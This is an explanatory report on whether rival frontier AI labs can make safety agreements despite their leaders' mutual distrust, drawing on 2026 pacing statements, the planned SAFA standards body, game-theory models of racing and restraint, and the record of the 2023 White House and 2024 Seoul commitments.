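# Can rival AI labs make safety agreements when their leaders distrust each other?

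## The labs, their quarrels and the agreements they have discussed

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, which can write software, answer questions and work through long tasks on their own. The best-known are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, led by chief executive Sam Altman; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, led by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, co-founded and chaired by Demis Hassabis; Meta, led by Mark Zuckerberg; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, led by Elon Musk. They compete for the same customers, researchers and computer chips. In September 2026 the leaders of all of these labs except Meta said publicly that AI development should slow down.

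A safety agreement is any arrangement in which two or more labs accept safety duties towards each other. It can be as limited as a promise to share accident reports or as demanding as a cap on how fast each lab's models may improve. The labs have discussed both. They have also spent years accusing each other of dishonesty, in court and elsewhere.

### What a lab loses by acting alone

A lab can adopt some safety measures without an agreement. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hosting evaluators costs a lab some money and exposes some of its secrets to outsiders, but it need not delay the lab's next model.

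If a lab holds back a finished model for three months of extra testing, it falls behind its rivals, who spend those months selling their own models and earning revenue that helps to pay for the chips to train the next ones. The public is only a little safer, because the rivals' models are in use anyway. Each lab therefore has a reason to skip the delay, even if all of them would prefer that everyone delayed.

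*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by lab employees, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed it, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

### How the leaders came to distrust each other

Much of the hostility between the leaders began at OpenAI. Musk and Altman were among its founders in 2015. Amodei was its vice-president of research until 2020, when he left with several senior colleagues over the company's direction and co-founded Anthropic (Chaudhary, 2026, *What is the rivalry between OpenAI CEO Altman and Anthropic CEO Dario?*). Musk and Amodei now run two of OpenAI's main rivals.

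On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted him out were gone. The board had the formal power to overrule its chief executive but could not enforce its decision, so a lab would be unwise to rely solely on a rival's board to make the rival keep a safety agreement.

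Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in February 2024, accusing them of abandoning the company's founding purpose for profit. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had broken a promise, so each side can go on believing its own account. Four weeks later a federal judge dismissed xAI's separate suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Musk had also sued Apple and OpenAI together.

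The quarrel between Altman and Amodei has extended into advertising and politics. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking the advertisements in ChatGPT. Goldman's *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (2026) treats them as the start of "AI's trash talk era", and Altman called the campaign "clearly dishonest". At a summit in New Delhi on 19 February, India's prime minister had a line of leaders raise their joined hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei stood side by side but did not join hands, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman-Amodei Hand-Holding Snub Goes Viral at India AI Event* (2026). The picture spread worldwide, but it is weak evidence of anything. Altman said afterwards that he had been "sort of confused" about what to do, and Outlook Business' *From Colleagues to Combatants* acknowledges that the incident may have been a misunderstanding.

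The clash that followed was more serious. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it failed to reach a deal like OpenAI's with his department. Amodei then called many of Altman's comments "straight up lies" and OpenAI's messaging "safety theater", according to Fortune (2026). Someone who believes a rival's safety promises are for show will give little weight to the next one unless he can check it.

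### Trust in a person and confidence in what he will do

None of this rules out a safety agreement, because leaders can distrust each other's character and still trust each other to keep a deal. Each needs to believe that the other will keep his word, but the reason doesn't have to be honesty or shared values. It may be only that a breach would be discovered and would hurt him more than it helped.

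In September 2026, Musk's side settled with Apple in the case against Apple and OpenAI, and the judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Parties to a lawsuit often settle without coming to like each other because a court can hold both to what they signed, but rival labs have no equivalent way to enforce a promise to slow down.

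A low opinion of the other side's character still makes agreements harder. The less one lab's leader believes another, the more evidence he will demand and the more readily he will interpret an ambiguous act as cheating.

### Four kinds of agreement

The agreements that labs could make fall into four kinds. The table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Kind of agreement | What each lab promises | What it gives up | What a cheat gains |
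|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing information | To tell the others about accidents, attacks and newly found dangers | Some secrecy, some embarrassment | The others' warnings, without giving its own |
| Common standards | To meet the same minimum rules on testing, security and reporting | The freedom to choose cheaper rules | The money and time that compliance costs |
| Joint testing | To submit models to shared tests before release | Sole control over unreleased models | An earlier release, or a dangerous ability kept hidden |
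| Limits on pace | To keep the growth of its models' abilities below an agreed rate | The chance to pull ahead | A lead that rivals may never close |

Most of the ordering follows from the last column. A lab that withholds an accident report leaves the others slightly worse informed, but a lab that secretly trains a much stronger model while the rest hold back may win the race the agreement was meant to slow. Labs will therefore want far better evidence before they sign an agreement to hold back on training.

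The order is only a rough guide. Reporting a serious accident can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, and may well hurt a lab more than adopting a testing standard would. The kinds also overlap. For example, a standard that forbids releasing a model until it passes a demanding test is in effect a limit on pace. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

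### The calls for pacing in 2026

The employees' statement appeared in July 2026 with 1,171 signatures. Its signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, so that AI development could be slowed if necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

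The signatories matter as much as the text. They include Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. An opinion is common knowledge when everyone holds it and everyone knows that the others do. A manager who privately favoured a slower pace could no longer assume that nobody at the rival firms agreed. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government stepped in.

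Hassabis made a more concrete proposal on 14 July, suggesting a US-led standards body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The date comes from *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". The same week, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was considering a slowdown at the frontier and might coordinate it with other labs, though he could not say whether all of them would agree. Oreskovic (2026) reports both events in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*.

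At ten in the morning New York time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that the labs must pace the frontier (times from Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). An hour later Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, quoted it with the words "Dario is right". At half past twelve Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Hassabis, the most guarded of the four, wrote at seven in the evening that the direction was correct but "the details need working through".

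It is striking that four such rivals said this within nine hours, but it is less clear what they agreed on. A general direction is easy to endorse, and Berkowitz himself wondered whether they meant the same thing by "slow".

Altman had hinted at something firmer in an interview recorded the day before. *Fortune*'s editor asked him why he did not meet with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan. "I think that will happen," he replied, adding that he would not "pre-announce private discussions". Oreskovic could not establish whether a pact would halt certain work or slow work generally, or how anyone would monitor the parties.

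Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already privately discussing a joint standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that the talks had been going on for several weeks, and compared them to the long-standing cooperation on safety between competing aviation companies. Kitson (2026) summarises his remarks under the headline *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, but Lehane described work in progress, not a signed agreement.

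### What the talks have produced

The main result so far is a plan for a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027 and run it themselves, without government oversight.

李 gives a longer account in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents and security breaches, spell out how labs should carry out safety promises they had already made, and certify independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards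 and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some planners doubted that it had the resources to do all that was needed.

Of the four kinds of agreement, this is a plan for common standards, with some reporting of information and perhaps joint testing later. The listed duties do not include a limit on pace, which the leaders had endorsed twelve days earlier. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, no one had set out what powers SAFA would have against a lab that ignored its rules.

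SAFA's membership also leaves a gap, because Musk's company is not one of the three founders. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably not be covered by the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could reach them later if their models became capable enough. A founder that accepted burdensome duties could therefore fall behind a strong competitor outside the body.

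The three companies first wanted a body with federal involvement, and the White House drafted an executive order to create one. Stan reports that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, while 李 attributes its failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three labs to agree among themselves before the government went any further.

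By 6 December 2026, neither a launch of SAFA nor the text of an agreement between the three labs had become public. A separate government accord has firmer dates. Its six signers have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

### The suspicion of self-interest

Late on 12 September David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to prove they meant what they said by pacing frontier AI development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he wrote, the day's announcements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established firms to obtain rules that serve themselves. He had also spent the day promoting the argument that an American slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei partly concedes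 this, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead.

The suspicion has some support. Elections were 51 days away and members of Congress were pressing for action. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI, and Berkowitz judged that publicly embracing safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Some people in the industry similarly fear that SAFA will become a barrier to entry, with the largest labs writing standards that smaller developers, especially those with open models, must meet without having had a say in them.

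There is also evidence on the other side. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. If that is the real reason, postponing a very large share sale is an expensive gesture.

Sacks's challenge is a poor test of sincerity, though. A cynical lab would not slow down alone because it never intended to, but a sincere lab might not either, because it expects its rivals to overtake it and gain the influence it gives up. An observer would learn more from whether a lab accepts inspection by people it did not choose and penalties it cannot waive. Self-interest alone is not a reason to expect a deal to fail, since a lab is more likely to keep a promise that also serves its own interests. The danger is that the deal would serve only the interests of the three founders.

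Altman has since met the challenge, at least in words. According to Stan, he told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. Amodei and Musk have each accused him of deceit, so they can rely on that statement only as far as they can check it.

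## When a deal can hold between parties that distrust each other

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can quantify how confident one lab must be that another will hold back before it agrees to do the same. The models leave out almost everything else about the labs, so their numbers are not forecasts.

### Two labs and four outcomes

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or to restrain themselves by slowing down or testing for longer, and neither knows the other's choice when making its own. Each lab's leaders give every possible outcome a score, called a payoff, that combines money, standing and safety according to how much they value each.

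| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab restrains** | R = 6: both are safer and neither falls behind | S = 0: it falls behind and the danger remains |
| **This lab races** | T = 5: it pulls ahead, at greater risk | P = 2: neither pulls ahead and the danger is greatest |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order and the gaps between them matter.

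With these payoffs, a lab does better by restraining if its rival restrains (6 rather than 5) and by racing if its rival races (2 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither lab would gain by switching alone. Both labs prefer mutual restraint, but if they are already racing, the first to slow down sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0.

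### How sure of its rival a lab must be

Let p be the chance, in one lab's estimation, that the rival will restrain. Restraint then earns the lab pR + (1 − p)S on average, and racing earns pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is better when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

The left side is the gain from matching a rival that restrains. The right side is the loss from restraining while the rival races. They balance at a threshold, p*:

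p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3

The lab should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Amodei and Musk might well think Altman is less likely than that to hold back.

Now suppose that inspectors would discover a breach within weeks instead of a year. A lab that restrained while its rival cheated could start racing again before it fell far behind, so S rises from 0 to 1.5. The threshold becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. The lab can now accept a deal with a rival it thinks will probably cheat, even though the rival is no more honest than before. Verification, meaning evidence of compliance that does not depend on a party's word, replaces trust by lowering the amount of it that a deal needs.

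Early discovery probably lowers T as well, because the cheating lab keeps its head start for less time. If T falls to 4, the threshold drops again, to 1/5. All this assumes that the other lab can act on the warning. If it has broken up its training team or given up its chips, S stays near zero however early it learns of the cheating.

A lab's confidence in its rival also depends on what it thinks the rival believes about it. Suppose each lab puts the chance that the other is willing to hold back at 70 percent, just above the two-thirds threshold. If each also suspects that a willing rival has a one in ten chance of racing anyway because it doubts the lab's intentions, the estimated chance of restraint falls to 63 percent and both labs race, even if both wanted the deal.

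The solution is common knowledge. In the strict sense, a fact is common knowledge among the labs when each lab knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Public declarations such as the employees' statement help create common knowledge among all the labs, while private assurances between two chief executives can't do this for the other labs. But a declaration can only reveal a preference for restraint that the labs already have.

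Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, use the same inequality in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to identify five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. The last column gives illustrative examples.

| Factor | Effect in the payoff model | What could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | A record of kept promises; openness about plans |
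| Shared upside | R rises | Customers who pay more for models that meet a common standard |
| Low exposure | S rises | Early detection; a right to resume racing |
| Low advantage | T falls | Fines, legal liability, loss of customers |
| Shared downside | P falls | Harsh regulation if everyone races |

In the stag hunt above, a one-point change in any of the four payoffs cuts the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. A drafter who cannot make the leaders trust each other can therefore work on the payoffs instead. Improving the payoffs can also build trust, because a lab that sees its rival's incentives improve has more reason to expect restraint. Askell and colleagues warn that this process can also run in reverse, with each side's visible distrust deepening the other's.

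### When cheating pays

Suppose instead that a secret head start would win a lab much of the market, so that T is 8. If its rival restrains, a lab gets 8 by racing and 6 by restraining. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Each lab does better to race whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 6 by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which T > R > P > S.

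Confidence no longer helps, because a lab gains by racing even when it is certain its rival will show restraint. Early warning alone doesn't help either, because with S at 1.5, restraint next to a racing rival is still worth less than 2. For the deal to hold, a lab that breaches it has to lose something as a result.

One repair is a penalty. If a lab that races alone loses L whenever inspectors catch it, and they catch it with probability q, cheating is worth T − qL. Restraint is then at least as good a reply to a restrained rival if

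qL ≥ T − R

Here T − R is 2. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, L must be at least 4, and if they catch only one in ten, L must be at least 20. Poor inspection therefore requires very large penalties, which labs may refuse to accept or be unable to pay.

Only just meeting this condition is not enough for a nervous lab. When qL is exactly 2, cheating and restraint are worth the same against a restrained rival, so the lab would have to be certain of its rival's restraint to choose restraint itself. When qL is 3, the value of cheating falls to 5, which restores the stag hunt and its threshold of two-thirds. The penalty stops cheating from being the obvious choice, but the labs still need some confidence in each other.

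The other repair is repetition. Labs that meet again and again can threaten to race if they find a breach. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight that a lab gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's, and let k be the detection lag, the number of periods between a breach and its discovery. A lab that always restrains earns R in every period. A lab that cheats earns T for k periods and then P for ever, because its rival responds by racing. Adding up the discounted payoffs gives

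R / (1 − δ) ≥ T(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ) + Pδ^k / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T at 8, the right side is 2/6, or one-third. If δ is 0.8, the lag can be at most four periods, since 0.8^4 is 0.41 and 0.8^5 is 0.328, just under one-third. Restraint has a total payoff of 30, compared with 27.7 for a breach that goes unnoticed for four periods and 30.2 for one that goes unnoticed for five. A more patient lab, with a δ of 0.9, would keep the deal with a lag of up to ten periods, while a less patient one, with a δ of 0.5, would keep it only if its rival discovered breaches after a single period.

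*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) obtains a similar result from a fuller model. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research advances more slowly. Once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the risk of disaster, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race, is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable but lasting mutual pacing is not. If the risk is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable but all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, either racing or pacing can last.

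The gap between these limits is (1 − g)β, so the more the firms can hurt each other, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on their expectations. In that range, if firms can conceal unreleased models, pacing survives only if cheating is detected within a certain time, because a firm that cheats uses the delay to build a lead that it keeps after discovery. Embedded evaluators, like those that Anthropic has promised to admit, can shorten the delay. But when the risk is low, no inspection is fast enough to sustain pacing.

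In this model, both firms know how dangerous the technology is. Real labs disagree about the danger, and a lab that thinks it is small may have good reason to race even if its rival would be willing to slow down.

### Why a large prize, more labs or a false alarm can undo a deal

The formulas assume there will always be another round. If the first lab to build a sufficiently powerful system could shut the others out for good, they would have no later round to punish it. A very large T has nearly the same effect. With δ at 0.8 and the other payoffs unchanged, a lab does better by cheating once T exceeds 22, even if its rival discovers the cheating after one period. Askell and colleagues point out that fast progress could have this effect even without a sudden leap, by making a long series of encounters more like a single one.

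The threat of a shared catastrophe may not stop labs from racing. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however great the catastrophe if the winner's advantage is large enough. A penalty may not help if the winner becomes too powerful for anyone to collect it, so the labs would have to hand over the money or rights at stake beforehand.

The more labs a deal includes, the more confident each lab must be in every other. Suppose five labs sign, and restraint benefits them only if all five show it. To be two-thirds sure of all four rivals, a lab must be about 90 percent sure of each, if it judges them independently. Even with early detection and a threshold of one-third, it must be 76 percent sure of each. Punishment also becomes harder to target, because a lab that resumes racing in response to one violator also harms the three labs that kept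 their word.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives a separate reason to worry about the number of firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's. In the paper's model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

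False alarms weaken a deal even when both labs are honest. Suppose that in each period inspectors have a probability f of wrongly reporting a breach, after which both labs go back to racing for good. The deal's future is then worth less, so δ in the repeated-play formula falls to δ(1 − f). If f is 10 percent, a δ of 0.8 becomes 0.72, and the longest tolerable lag falls from four periods to three. The deal would also last only ten periods on average before a false alarm ended it.

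Some forgiveness helps, as Askell and colleagues note, because it keeps one mistake from starting a cycle of retaliation. But every period that a lab spends checking whether an alarm is real lets a lab that is cheating collect T for another period. An agreement therefore needs quick ways to find evidence and to settle disputes about it. Ambiguous duties make those disputes harder to settle, since the labs may honestly disagree about whether an act was a breach.

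### When it is dangerous to know how far a rival has got

Even if detection makes deals easier, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason for caution about labs showing each other everything. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

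Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At full enmity (e = 1) a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Setting μ to 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
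|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and here more teams make it more dangerous. Public information about capabilities can also make it more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the runner-up knows how much safety it must give up to overtake, and the leader cuts its own safety just far enough to make overtaking not worth the risk. The leader's safety level is then its margin divided by the level of enmity, e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about their positions can't cut safety in response to a close rival.

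Public knowledge of capabilities can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, half enmity and μ at only 0.5, which makes cutting corners more important than ability, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 67 percent when every team knows both capabilities.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the result further. The earlier model assumes that the highest score always wins. The 2023 model allows for luck, so a team that is slightly behind may still finish first. It finds that public information is then less risky than private information, unless small leads decide the race. Rivals who learn they are far apart can relax, and this outweighs the danger of learning they are close. The paper's historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which went ahead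 amid uncertainty about Germany's progress. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail.

Neither model includes an agreement that information could help enforce. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs. Their warning about information applies to knowledge of a rival's capability, but a deal depends on knowledge of its conduct. An inspector can often confirm that a lab ran a promised test without revealing how well the model did. Conduct and capability are harder to separate when a lab promises to limit its pace, because rivals can roughly infer its progress from proof that it is complying.

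Even a safety warning can reveal too much about a lab's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous ability in its own system and can publish verified evidence of it. The warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the lab is ahead, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. A rival may respond by starting its next training run sooner. Labs that would lose the most from this response therefore stay silent more often. Paying labs to report can produce more warnings but also make a rival more likely to speed up after each one. Adding a confidential channel alongside the public one reduces that response.

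In Ding's model, a lab's voluntary warnings still reduce the danger overall if its only reward for reporting is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. There is also no firm evidence that real labs change their release schedules in response to a rival's warnings. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme soon after Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. But Ding says that public records cannot establish whether the disclosure altered OpenAI's release schedule.

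Faster monitoring of conduct can also backfire, though only within limits. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm can stop for good but fears that its rival is the kind that never will. The two can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows once it notices. When firms can quickly see whether a rival has stopped, they are more willing to go first. But a firm that should stop on the agreed date is also more tempted to wait for proof that the other has done so.

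In one worked example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. The firms can stop together when the average lag in observing each other is above about 2.3 units of time, and stopping first becomes worthwhile when the lag is below about 0.6. At lags in between, both firms race until disaster. Modestly better monitoring could therefore be worse than none, and a deal with a fixed starting date should penalize lateness.

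### Which game the labs are in

Many people assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed "fanciful", a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts its analysis of the United States and China from a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Most of this dispute concerns governments, but the labs' payoffs can take the same form.

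The LessWrong post argues for a stag hunt. Suppose that being first to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, is worth W if the builder can control it and costs everyone D if nobody can. Let d be the chance of losing control. A side that builds while the other holds back can expect (1 − d)W − dD. If neither builds, nothing changes and the payoff is 0. Mutual restraint therefore beats building alone when

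d > W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make holding back worthwhile when the rival also holds back. If disaster is only as bad as victory is good, the chance must be 50 percent. How bad it would be to lose to the rival does not affect these thresholds, because they assume that the rival is holding back. Fear of losing does make a side less willing to hold back when it doubts that the rival will.

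One commenter on the post objected that leaders might value winning far more than the post assumes, for example if they expected a controlled superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. A more practical problem is that the model only lets labs choose between building and not building. A lab that had promised to slow down could train a little faster than agreed, which might win it valuable business while adding only slightly to the danger. For small breaches like this, the prisoner's dilemma seems a more plausible model.

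In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how far apart the rivals are and how much the winner gains. They find that if the catastrophe is bad enough, both sides pause without needing any assurance. If it is less severe, the rivals face a stag hunt, in which each side will pause only if it expects the other to. If it is less severe still, racing is the only stable outcome, especially when the rivals are nearly level. In another case, the leader would pause but the laggard would race to catch up.

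This last possibility is a problem for any agreement that treats all labs alike, because the labs may not all be in the same game. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technology competition between states, examines a trade that might help, in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of work and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

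In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor. If she is right, some labs are racing by mistake, and better information about the danger could slow them down without a deal. The belief that others are racing can also sustain a race by itself, because in a stag hunt it is enough to make racing the sensible choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this belief among the four assumptions behind the case for racing.

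Public statements by two lab leaders fit the stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These answers are weak evidence of either man's intentions, because a leader who planned to cheat would also want his rivals to think that he would stop if they did.

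Drafters can write an agreement without settling whether the labs face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues note that any change to the payoffs or probabilities that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some changes that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. For an agreement to share accident reports, where a lab gains little by cheating, public assurances may be enough. For a limit on the pace of development, it is safer to assume that a lab would benefit from cheating and to include penalties and fast detection from the start.

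## What became of the labs' earlier promises

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have made joint safety promises to governments and the public. No company accepted a duty towards its rivals, so these were not safety agreements in the full sense. But they faced the same competitive pressure that an agreement between rivals would, so anyone drafting one can learn from which promises lasted.

### The White House commitments of 2023

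On 21 July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to:

- have insiders and outsiders probe their models for dangerous abilities before release, which is called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy;
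- make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model;
- research the risks that AI poses to society;
- apply AI to problems such as disease and climate change.

The red-teaming was to cover biological and cyber threats and models' ability to copy themselves, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records. In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to join.

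None of the commitments had a deadline, and nobody had the job of checking whether the labs kept them. They were also non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out.

The companies kept one promise almost at once. The information-sharing commitment included setting up or joining a forum for common safety standards, and within a week Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. This was easy to do, and anyone could see that they had done it.

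*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. It gave credit only for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

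A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company left its weights unguarded. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. The overall average is also a poor guide to the frontier labs, since the sixteen companies include firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which are not competing to build the most capable general models. But a rival lab would have had little more evidence than the researchers did. If it cannot see that a promise has been kept, the promise gives it no reason to think the other side more likely to show restraint.

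### The frameworks promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. Anthropic signed too, and four more companies joined later.

Each signer promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The framework was due by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and had to define thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

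The first of these promises was easy to check because it required each company to publish a document by a set date. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve of the twenty signers as having published frameworks by March 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in the week or so before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs before the deadline was set in Seoul, so it can't explain why they had frameworks.

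A lab can also meet a deadline with a document that has little in it. xAI met the date with a draft that applied only to unspecified future models, and said it would publish a revised version within three months. In *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (2025), Wiggers reported that the new date, 10 May, had passed without any acknowledgement from the company. xAI published the final version on 20 August. METR's count includes xAI because the draft, despite its limited scope, was a published framework.

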